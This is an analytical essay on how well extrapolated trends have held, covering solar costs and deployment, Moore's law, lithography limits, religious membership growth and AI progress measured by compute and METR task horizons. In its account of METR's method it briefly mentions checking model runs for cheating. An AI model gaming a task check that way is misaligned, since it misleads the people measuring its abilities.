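Solar modules (finished panels) cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The drift lowers the logarithm of cost by 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030, so the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents in 2013 dollars. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.13. Under this forecast, modules had a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the same drift had been estimated from only five yearly changes, the 95% range would have run from half a cent to more than $4.

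The same calculation gives 25 cents for 2025. Chinese manufacturers sold modules that year for around 10 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars, so the central forecast was more than three times the actual price. That price was still within the 95% range, which went down to 5 cents. Some of the price drop may not last, because Chinese factories could make far more modules than they could sell, and many sold them at a loss.

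A forecast for solar electricity, by contrast, was too optimistic. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They noted that electricity from large plants typically costs about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents. The world average for new large plants in 2020 was about 5.7 cents, so the forecast was about 30% too low. The other parts of a solar plant have not become cheaper as quickly as the modules.

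### Expert panels and energy models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared simple models like these with panels of experts, who gave estimates and ranges for future energy costs in surveys between 2007 and 2016. The four models extended past costs using either time or cumulative production.

The models' central forecasts for 2019 were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study. The models' ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. But both methods underestimated progress in five of the six. The forecasts covered related energy technologies over at most ten years, so a single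 cause, such as generous subsidies, could have made many of them wrong together.

Experts may hesitate to forecast a large fall in costs even when they know the trend. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that fast. Experts do revise their forecasts when costs fall. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), wind specialists expected future costs to be about 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015.

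The large models that inform climate policy did worse. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, to about a fifth of their 2010 level. At the average projected rate, 2020 costs would have been nearly four times what they were. Extending solar's long-run decline of about 10% a year would also have overestimated 2020 costs, but only by a factor of 1.8.

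Only some technologies have become cheaper since 2022. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that expert forecasts put batteries for electric trucks at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price that battery packs had already reached by 2024. The average cost of electricity from new onshore wind farms barely changed between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Electrolyser projects in Europe and the United States became more expensive as inflation and interest rates rose. Way and colleagues had expected all these costs to keep falling as production grew, although their forecast ranges for electrolysers were very wide.

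### Falling costs and slowing deployment

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated solar deployment, as an illustration. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and total energy use by 2.6% a year since 1965. If both trends continued, solar would supply more than 11% of the world's energy in 2025 and 20% by 2027. The actual share in 2025 was about 4%, counting solar, as they did, by the fuel a power station would have burned. The extrapolation overestimated solar's share of energy, and their cost forecast overestimated the price of solar modules. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

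Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, fitted S-curves to national data and selected the countries where growth had stopped accelerating. At its fastest, onshore wind typically added 0.8% of a country's electricity supply a year, and solar 0.6%. At 0.8% a year, wind would need 25 years to supply another fifth of the country's electricity. Countries that adopted wind and solar later had not reached higher peaks, although they could buy cheaper equipment. Cherp and colleagues found that solar grows faster worldwide, by more than 3.3% of supply a year, in a quarter of the scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

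The S-shape was partly an assumption, and *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' essay on the study for the Breakthrough Institute, describes it as their premise. A country whose growth has paused can look as if it has passed its peak growth rate, and some peaks have since turned out to be much higher. Solar rose from about 2% of Hungary's electricity in 2018 to 25% in 2024, or nearly four percentage points a year. Worldwide, the solar generation added in 2025 equalled about 2% of electricity supply, more than three times the typical national peak in the study.

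Extending the global trend has worked better so far. WRI, an environmental research group, reports that the combined share of wind and solar in the world's electricity grew by 15% a year from 2015 to 2020, and warns that such growth cannot continue for long. At that rate, the share would have risen from about 9% in 2020 to 19% in 2025, and it actually reached about 17%. Growth can slow in some countries without immediately slowing the world total, because other countries may still be accelerating.

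Wagenvoort fitted a curve that slows more gradually than it accelerates, and tested it on past technologies. Like Modis, he found that fitted ceilings tend to be too low, in his case even when the data cover 30% of the curve. His central forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly as much useful energy as the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000 TWh. The top of that range is nearly six times today's total consumption, so the growth curve alone is of little use for predicting demand. His wind forecast is much lower and narrower, at about 5,000 TWh with a range of 4,000 to 17,000.

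Small technologies such as rooftop solar and heat pumps can spread faster than large power stations, because each purchase is cheaper and less risky. But *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that their growth is harder to project, because it depends on many local factors and the historical records are often short.

Costs can keep falling while deployment slows in one country, because manufacturers learn from production for the whole world. Italy installed more than 9 GW of solar capacity in 2011, when subsidies were generous, but less than 1 GW a year from 2014 to 2021. From 2011 to 2021, module prices fell by about four-fifths as China and other countries bought far more. A crowded grid or a refused building permit can also prevent installation even when panels are cheaper.

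Costs would also keep falling, but more slowly, if yearly installations stopped growing worldwide. The world had about 2,900 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025 and was adding roughly 600 GW a year. At that constant pace, capacity would double in about five years and double again in the following ten. If each doubling cut costs by 23%, they would fall by about 5% a year during the first doubling and by less than 3% a year during the second. An analyst who saw only the falling costs could easily miss that installations had stopped growing.

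### Damped trends

Farmer and Lafond's rule continues the average past trend at full strength. Statisticians often use a damped trend instead, which shrinks the growth a little each period:

forecast h periods ahead = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest trend

The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.9, total projected future growth cannot exceed nine times the latest yearly change.

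Damped trends have done well in the M competitions, a series of large forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Organisers give entrants the early part of each data series and score their forecasts against the rest. The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. A standard damped method had an average percentage error of 12.7%, compared with 13.8% for the undamped version. The undamped version did worse than a similar method that ignored trends, which had an error of 13.1%.

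The undamped method extended each trend as a straight line. An exponential would have risen faster, so these results are a strong reason not to extend recent growth by default. But the forecasts reached at most six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. The methods also gave most weight to recent changes, which in business data are often noise. Farmer and Lafond averaged over the whole record, so one unusual year affected their forecasts less and they had less need for damping.

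The technology back-tests give only weak support for damping. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, so mild damping might have helped. But in the study by Meng and colleagues, damping would have made the models' forecasts worse for most of the energy technologies, because those forecasts were already too pessimistic.

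The forecast depends heavily on the strength of the damping. With φ = 0.9 applied to the logarithm of cost, a forecaster in 2013 would have expected solar modules never to fall below about 33 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, but they did so before 2020. With φ = 0.98, the central forecast for 2030 would be 20 cents, compared with 15 cents without damping. Mild damping adds little error if the trend continues, but it also gives little protection if the trend stops abruptly.

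### Survivors in the databases

The technologies in these databases are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of continuous price and production data, so a product that failed after six years could not qualify. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" because their data come from published examples of experience curves. Researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a product that never became cheaper.

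Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen about 14% a year. They judged improvement from the whole record, including years after the forecasts began, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for a decade and then became expensive again could therefore be dropped, and its bad forecasts would be missing from the results.

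The dates of the data may also have helped. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of making many chemicals. American milk, with a 79-year record, supplies about a fifth of the forecasts, but Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they weighted every technology equally and when they repeated the test on random halves of the sample. The random-halves test shows that a few unusual technologies did not produce the pattern, but it cannot correct for technologies missing from the sample.

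Survivorship bias makes continued improvement look more common than it is, especially since Way and colleagues report that most technologies have never had a lasting fall in cost. The error ranges are therefore more trustworthy for a technology with decades of steady improvement than for one that has just begun to improve. The bias does not explain why errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicted, or why longer records made forecasts more accurate. A fairer back-test would select technologies using only the data available at each forecast date and keep those that later failed.

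## Why some trends lasted and others stalled

The table compares the main cases. The second column gives the number of years from the projection until growth fell below the projected rate and stayed there. Two rows use an extension of a past trend instead of a known forecast.

| Projection | Years the rate held | Projected ÷ actual | Immediate cause of any slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mormon membership, 50% a decade (Stark, 1984) | 7 | 1.6 (2025) | Fewer births, poor retention |
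| Mormon membership, 30% a decade (Stark, 1984) | 18 | 0.84 (2025) | Fewer births, poor retention |
| German socialist votes (Engels, 1891) | 0 | 1.4–1.6 (1900) | Slow gains outside the working class |
| World population (von Foerster, 1960) | 14 | 6.7 (2023) | Smaller families |
| Components per chip, doubling yearly (Moore, 1965) | about 10 | 1–2 (1975) | Little wasted space left on chips |
| Transistors per processor, doubling every two years (Moore, 1975) | about 40 | 1–2 (2024) | Chips near the maximum printable size |
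| Clock speed of 10 GHz by 2010 (Intel, 2000) | 4 | 2.6 (2010) | Heat |
| Aircraft speed record (extended from 1965) | 0 | 25 (2026) | Little demand for faster aircraft |
| US nuclear capacity (Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s) | about 3 | 10 (2000) | Rising costs, weak electricity demand |
| US electricity sales, 7% a year (utilities, 1973) | 0 | 1.6 (1983) | Higher prices |
| Internet traffic, doubling every 100 days (telecom executives, late 1990s) | 0 | 1,000–1,900 (2000) | First rush of new users over |
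| Beyond Meat's revenue, doubling yearly (extended from 2019) | 0 | 70 (2025) | Too few repeat purchases |
| World solar capacity (IEA, 2010) | Growth beat the projection | 0.08 (2024) | None before 2026 |
| Solar panel cost, falling 10% a year (Farmer and Lafond, from 2013) | 12 so far | over 3 (2025) | None; cost fell faster than projected |

Five of the projected rates failed immediately. Recent data would have shown that the internet figure was wrong, but Engels and the utilities had just seen rapid growth. They could have anticipated the failure only if they had known something about what was driving that growth.

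Fourteen hand-picked cases cannot support a statistical rule about which trends last, because seven possible explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. The choice of cases can also change the result. In *The Secular Transition*, Cragun and Lawson (2010) found that Mormon growth in Russia and Eurasia averaged 11% a year across only the countries where the church was growing, but about 3% across all countries. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses, and each has some evidence behind it but fails in at least one case.

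### People who join and people who leave

A movement slows down once it has reached most of the people who might join. Cragun and Lawson tested this on the yearly growth of Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists in almost every country where they had members. The larger the Witnesses' share of a country's population, the more slowly they grew, which suggests that only a limited number of people find their message attractive. The effect was weaker for the Adventists. The best single predictor of growth was recent growth in the same country, so extrapolation may still work for a few years as the number of potential members shrinks.

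Losses lower the ceiling as well as the growth rate. Suppose that members recruit at a rate b a year while the movement is small, that a fraction d of them leave each year, and that K people might ever join. If N have joined, the growth rate is

b × (1 − N/K) − d

A movement stops growing when its membership reaches K × (1 − d/b), where K is the pool of potential members, b is the initial yearly recruitment rate, and d is the yearly loss rate. A movement that initially recruits 6% a year and loses 3% starts out growing at 3% and levels off at half its pool. If it loses 4.5% instead, it starts at 1.5% and levels off at a quarter. The formula assumes that people who leave can be won back. If they never return and nobody new enters the pool, the movement eventually shrinks, much as the Knights of Labor did.

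Counting only the people who join a movement can be misleading. In October 2026, Mormon leaders were pointing to record convert baptisms, according to Toone's *The majesty of this moment* (2026). Two months earlier, The Salt Lake Tribune's *For Latter-day Saints, the retention decline is more than a people problem* (2026) had described falling retention in the same church.

The Adventists are a counterexample for world totals. Their growth was slower in countries where they were already numerous, but Cragun and Lawson found no significant slowdown overall up to 2006. A church can keep growing exponentially for a long time by expanding in countries where it is still small. The size of the population is also little help in predicting when growth will end, since the Mormon church slowed down with about 0.2% of the world's people on its rolls.

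### More researchers for each doubling

Some trends last because the effort behind them keeps growing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues set out the calculation in a 2017 version of the paper. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They measured growth by the number of transistors on a processor, which had doubled about every two years since 1971, or a constant 35% a year if growth compounds continuously. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided it by the average income of male graduates. The result, the number of researchers that the money could have hired, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

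It took 18 times the effort to produce the same growth rate, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. On these figures, 1971's research effort would have produced growth of only about 2% a year in 2014.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. It falls to 8 under the narrowest industry-wide measure, which counts only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors. It rises to about 350 for Intel alone, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, in which case productivity has fallen less. Halving the growth in research effort to correct for this, which Bloom and colleagues consider extreme, would still leave a fourfold fall in productivity.

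Keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at a constant percentage took research effort that itself grew exponentially. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the need for more people is unsurprising, because after some 25 doublings, the next one adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first did. Measured in transistors added to a chip per researcher, productivity has risen more than 100,000-fold. But a forecaster who projects a constant percentage still needs to know how much research effort maintaining it requires.

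Without growth in research effort, the growth rate of chip density would have halved within about 10 years if research productivity falls with time, or about 15 years if it falls with each doubling of density. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in other areas, by about 5% a year for crop yields and at more than 85% of the firms they examined.

More research is not enough to save a trend, however. Chipmakers' research spending kept rising after 2004, but clock speeds barely moved.

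### Panels and power stations

A gigawatt of solar capacity takes about two million panels, while a gigawatt of nuclear capacity is typically one reactor. A panel manufacturer can change its process, see the result within weeks and apply the lesson to the next million panels. Reactors took so long to build that engineers often had to design the next one before they knew how the last one had turned out.

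Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, tested whether this difference matters more generally. They call technologies with small, cheap units "granular" and those with large, expensive units "lumpy". Across their sample of energy technologies, the granular ones spread faster and their costs fell by more with each doubling of production. Their costs still fell by more after the researchers excluded savings from making each unit bigger. In data on 350 electricity projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants tended to overrun their budgets by more. Larger solar farms, which mostly just have more of the same panels, tended to overrun by less, as did larger wind farms.

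The relationship is fairly loose. Unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in how long a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in how fast costs fell. Wilson and colleagues compared two quantities at a time, so other differences between the technologies, such as profitability, could explain part of the pattern.

The research linking small unit size to faster growth includes cars as a counterexample. A car is a fairly small unit, but cars spread slowly because they needed roads and changed where people lived and worked. Coal power is another counterexample, since building bigger plants accounted for almost three-quarters of the fall in American coal power costs between 1908 and 1970. Outside energy, plant-based burgers are small and highly repeatable products, but their sales stalled.

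### Parts that depend on one another

A product is harder to improve if changing one part means changing several others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this. Each attempt at innovation goes as follows:

1. Pick one component at random.
2. Give new random costs to that component and to the others that depend on it, d components in all.
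3. Keep the changes if the combined cost of those d components has fallen. Otherwise, go back to the old design.

With a single component whose cost can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a random new cost beats the current cost c is simply c. As costs fall, improvements become rarer, and cost ends up roughly proportional to one divided by the number of attempts. When components depend on one another, a lucky improvement in one part often comes with a worse result in another, so fewer attempts succeed. In the long run,

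cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. That is twice as many if γd is 1, eight times as many if it is 3, and 32 times as many if it is 5. A value of 3 gives a cost reduction of about 20% with each doubling of attempts, which is typical of real experience curves if cumulative production is a fair measure of attempts.

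The number of components affects how soon this pattern appears, but not how fast costs fall after that. One badly entangled component can hold back the whole product, because it comes to make up most of the cost as the others get cheaper. Progress then comes in rare jumps. Solar plants have a similar problem, since panels have become cheaper much faster than the rest of the plant.

The model may also explain why so many trends need growing inputs. For cost to fall by a fixed percentage each year, the number of attempts has to keep growing exponentially, as production does on an experience curve. Bloom and colleagues found that kind of growth in chip research.

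McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which with the cost history of each technology, but did not run the test. Computer chips look like a counterexample. Making one takes hundreds of steps, and a mistake in almost any of them can ruin it, but the cost of a transistor has fallen faster than that of almost anything else. Engineers also do better than the model's random guesses because they know which changes are likely to work and can redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another.

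### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil's theory that new technologies take over from old ones fits computing well. He charted the computing power that $1,000 could buy, which rose by about 14 powers of ten over the twentieth century. Five technologies contributed in turn: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, notes that researchers have found it useful for describing the history of many industries, including cars, cement and disk drives. But old technologies have also improved sharply when a rival appeared. Gas lighting, for example, improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company.

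Rocket planes already existed when the jet record stopped rising, but they did not replace jets. Kurzweil's chart covers a field where a practical replacement appeared every time, so it cannot show how often none appears.

### Paying for the next doubling

A trend also needs somebody to pay for the next step. Moore (1995) recalled in *1995 SPIE Speech* that his original argument was about cost. He reasoned that the most complex chip at any time would not be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component, because costs rose steeply beyond that point. Complexity would therefore grow as fast as better manufacturing made more complex chips economical.

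For decades, buyers got more for their money with each generation of chips. According to *Limits of Lithography* (2001), the cost of printing a silicon wafer stayed roughly constant while the number of transistors on each chip rose dramatically. The cost of a factory doubled about every four years, by an industry rule of thumb, but people found new uses for cheaper transistors, and sales grew enough to pay for the factories.

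Each time an airliner's speed doubles, the time saved on a given route halves. Doubling the speed from 900 km/h would take about three hours off a flight from London to New York. The next doubling would save an hour and a half and the one after that 45 minutes, while the engineering would become harder each time. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest draws a "Concorde analogy" between aircraft and chips, in which physical constraints and economics together set the limit.

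A trend can outlive its investors, though. Internet traffic kept growing after many of the companies that had laid its cables went bankrupt.

### Limits that moved

Physical limits seem to offer the firmest basis for a forecast, but experts often misjudge where they are. Chipmakers use optical lithography to print circuits, shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon. Henderson traced how experts predicted the limits of this method. The smallest feature it can print is

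k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where k depends on the chemicals and the process, and the numerical aperture is a measure of the size of the lens. In the late 1970s, experts thought that k was about 1, that the wavelength could not go much below 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and that the aperture could not exceed 0.167. This put the limit at 0.24/0.167, or about 1.4 microns.

The limit on the aperture came partly from chipmakers' habits. A larger lens prints finer lines but stays in focus over a shorter distance, equal to 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted this distance to be three times the size of the smallest feature, which limits the aperture to 0.5/3, or 0.167, when k is 1. They later learned to work with a distance equal to the feature size, which allows an aperture of 0.5 and features half a micron wide. Lens makers found ways to build the larger lenses,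 and better chemicals and process control lowered k.

By 1994 experts had moved the limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 microns and expected another method to replace it within three or four years. Instead, according to Semiconductor Digest, manufacturers eventually printed lines and gaps of 0.045 microns using light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns and water between the lens and the wafer. The industry did not adopt much shorter wavelengths for mass production until about 2019. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by 1994 because it expected the switch to come much sooner.

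The heat limit on clock speeds was harder to avoid. Other trends, such as nuclear construction and sales of plant-based meat, stalled nowhere near a physical limit. So being far from a limit is only weak evidence that a trend will continue. A nearby limit is strong evidence that a trend will end, unless engineers can get the same result another way.

### What forecasters could have known

A forecaster could usually have known how large each unit was, how many people could join, and whether research budgets were growing. Losses, such as members leaving the Mormon church, were often visible too. Engineers could in principle have measured how much the parts of a design depended on one another, but forecasters rarely tried to do so.

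It was much harder to know which limits would move and whether a successor would arrive. Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, analysts could have argued afterwards, convincingly but wrongly, that the wavelength of light had made this inevitable.

In February 2001, Gelsinger made a forecast of transistor count for 2010 that was nearly right and a forecast of clock speed that was far too high, so the two are a good test of why some trends lasted and others stalled.

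In 2001, no one could have used most of the explanations to distinguish between these two forecasts. Both concerned the same chips, so they involved the same researchers, factories and customers, as well as the same number of possible buyers, unit size and design complexity.

Transistor counts and clock speeds faced different physical limits. Experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977, and Intel was already using it to print features of 0.18 microns, below the limit that experts had given in 1994. That was a good reason to discount new warnings about transistor counts. For clock speed, Gelsinger himself warned about power in his paper. He recommended putting several processors on each chip instead, which needed more transistors but not a faster clock. A careful reader could have accepted his forecast for transistors but not the one for clock speed.

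That reader would have done worse a few years earlier. In 1995, some experts also had a technical reason to doubt that clock speeds could keep rising so fast, and they were wrong.

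## How extrapolations of AI progress have fared

Most projections of AI progress extend trends in either the computing power used to train models or the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete. The best-known estimate of growth in computing power turned out to be much too high. Task difficulty has so far risen faster than the best-known trend predicted, although forecasters who expected a sudden jump in 2025 were also wrong.

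### The 2018 compute trend

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would soon stop, though they did not forecast that it would continue.

Growth in the computing power used for training slowed almost at once. AlphaGo Zero, a go-playing program, topped the 2018 chart. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented 31 months later, in 2020, took about twice as much computing power to train, by OpenAI's figures. Growth at the 2018 rate would have been about 550-fold, so the extrapolation was nearly 300 times too high. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million. A run 300 times as large would have cost about $1.5 billion, more than Microsoft invested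 in OpenAI in 2019.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later measured slower growth than a doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. In 2024 Epoch put the growth at four- to fivefold a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months yields about 40,000 times as much compute as doubling every six months.

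Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from where OpenAI's chart starts and ends. The chart covered only about 15 systems, from AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two gaming graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large run for its time. The series therefore started low and ended high, like the German socialist vote when measured from its low point in 1881. Training compute kept growing exponentially, but the chart covered its fastest five years and so overstated the rate.

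### How METR measures a time horizon

Computing power is an input, and more of it does not necessarily make models more useful. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what models can do. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each solution works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve:

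ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are constants fitted for that model. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the task length t at which log₂(t) = α/β.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The curve through those two points implies that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, so GPT-5 would have about a one in four chance of completing a nine-hour task.

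A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so the horizon corresponds to the work of a new hire or freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would often need less time.

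METR counts only tasks that are hard to split up. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Finding a series of bugs is a long task if each bug appears only after the previous one is fixed.

### A shorter doubling time with each revision

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and without slowing, small changes in the data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

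In January 2026 METR revised its estimates. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was now 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

Part of this speed-up came from changing the test. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to about three and a half hours, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thought the new tasks were better but acknowledged that they measured something slightly different.

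METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The new tests include much longer tasks, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

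The January revision gave three doubling times, depending on the first year included. The table uses each one to project a year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 36 hours |
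| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 90 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the trend since 2023 came within about 10% of the actual figure. The trend from the longest record gave about half that figure, and the trend from the shortest gave more than twice as much. The trend since 2023 did well, but nobody had a strong reason in January to prefer that starting year. For a forecaster who gave all three rates equal weight, the highest forecast would have been almost five times the lowest after only twelve months. The November figure is also approximate and comes from a different set of tasks.

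METR's prediction about month-long tasks now looks cautious. A month is about 170 working hours, roughly two doublings beyond a week. At the latest doubling rate, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2027, before METR's deadline of early 2030.

### Forecasts with dates

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the horizon for the end of 2026 and reviewed her prediction two months later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, looked back on what very fast progress would have meant in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, included a curve for the 80% horizon. Readers compared that curve with GPT-5's results in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdko 2025).

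| Forecast | Date | Forecast horizon | Measured | Forecast ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast case | August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.5 |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | End of 2025 | 4 hours | About half an hour | 7.5 |
| Cotra's median, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours (November) | 0.6 |
| METR's 7-month trend, extended from February 2025 | November 2026 | 8 hours | About 40 hours | 0.2 |

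Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for a horizon of eight hours but did not firmly predict it. AI companies were putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success. This might have produced a sudden jump in performance on programming tasks. Instead, Greenblatt found that the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps. A model reached the eight-hour horizon about six months later, in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was longer than first measured, so the August forecast was only 2.2 times too high.

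The curve in *AI 2027* was hyperbolic. Each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, so if the first took four months, the curve would reach infinity after about 27 months. One reader thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the curve. The reader doubted that any model would improve on it eightfold by the end of the year, and none did. Another reader pointed out that the scenario had the best model passing 85% of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August 2025. The actual figure was about 75%, up from around 64% when the scenario came out.

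By another measure, AI progress is ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in November 2026 AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This relies on METR's estimate for a single company, Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up there of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project's own forecasting model also did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

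On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent faster growth was real. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative.

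Cotra did not put much weight on the 12-hour estimate, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She found other results more convincing. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and AI agents had built programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

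The November update supports her revision, though 40 hours was still at the edge of her original range. She had an up-to-date starting level but stayed close to an old growth rate. The electricity utilities made a similar mistake after 1973, but in the opposite direction.

### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted a levelling-off just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a standard S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, was 6 June 2025. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes in these data, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

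METR's results differed so much from those of Ge and colleagues partly because the two groups measured errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Their curve's typical error of about five minutes is small compared with GPT-5's horizon but as large as GPT-4's entire horizon, so the close fit is very weak evidence about growth before 2024.

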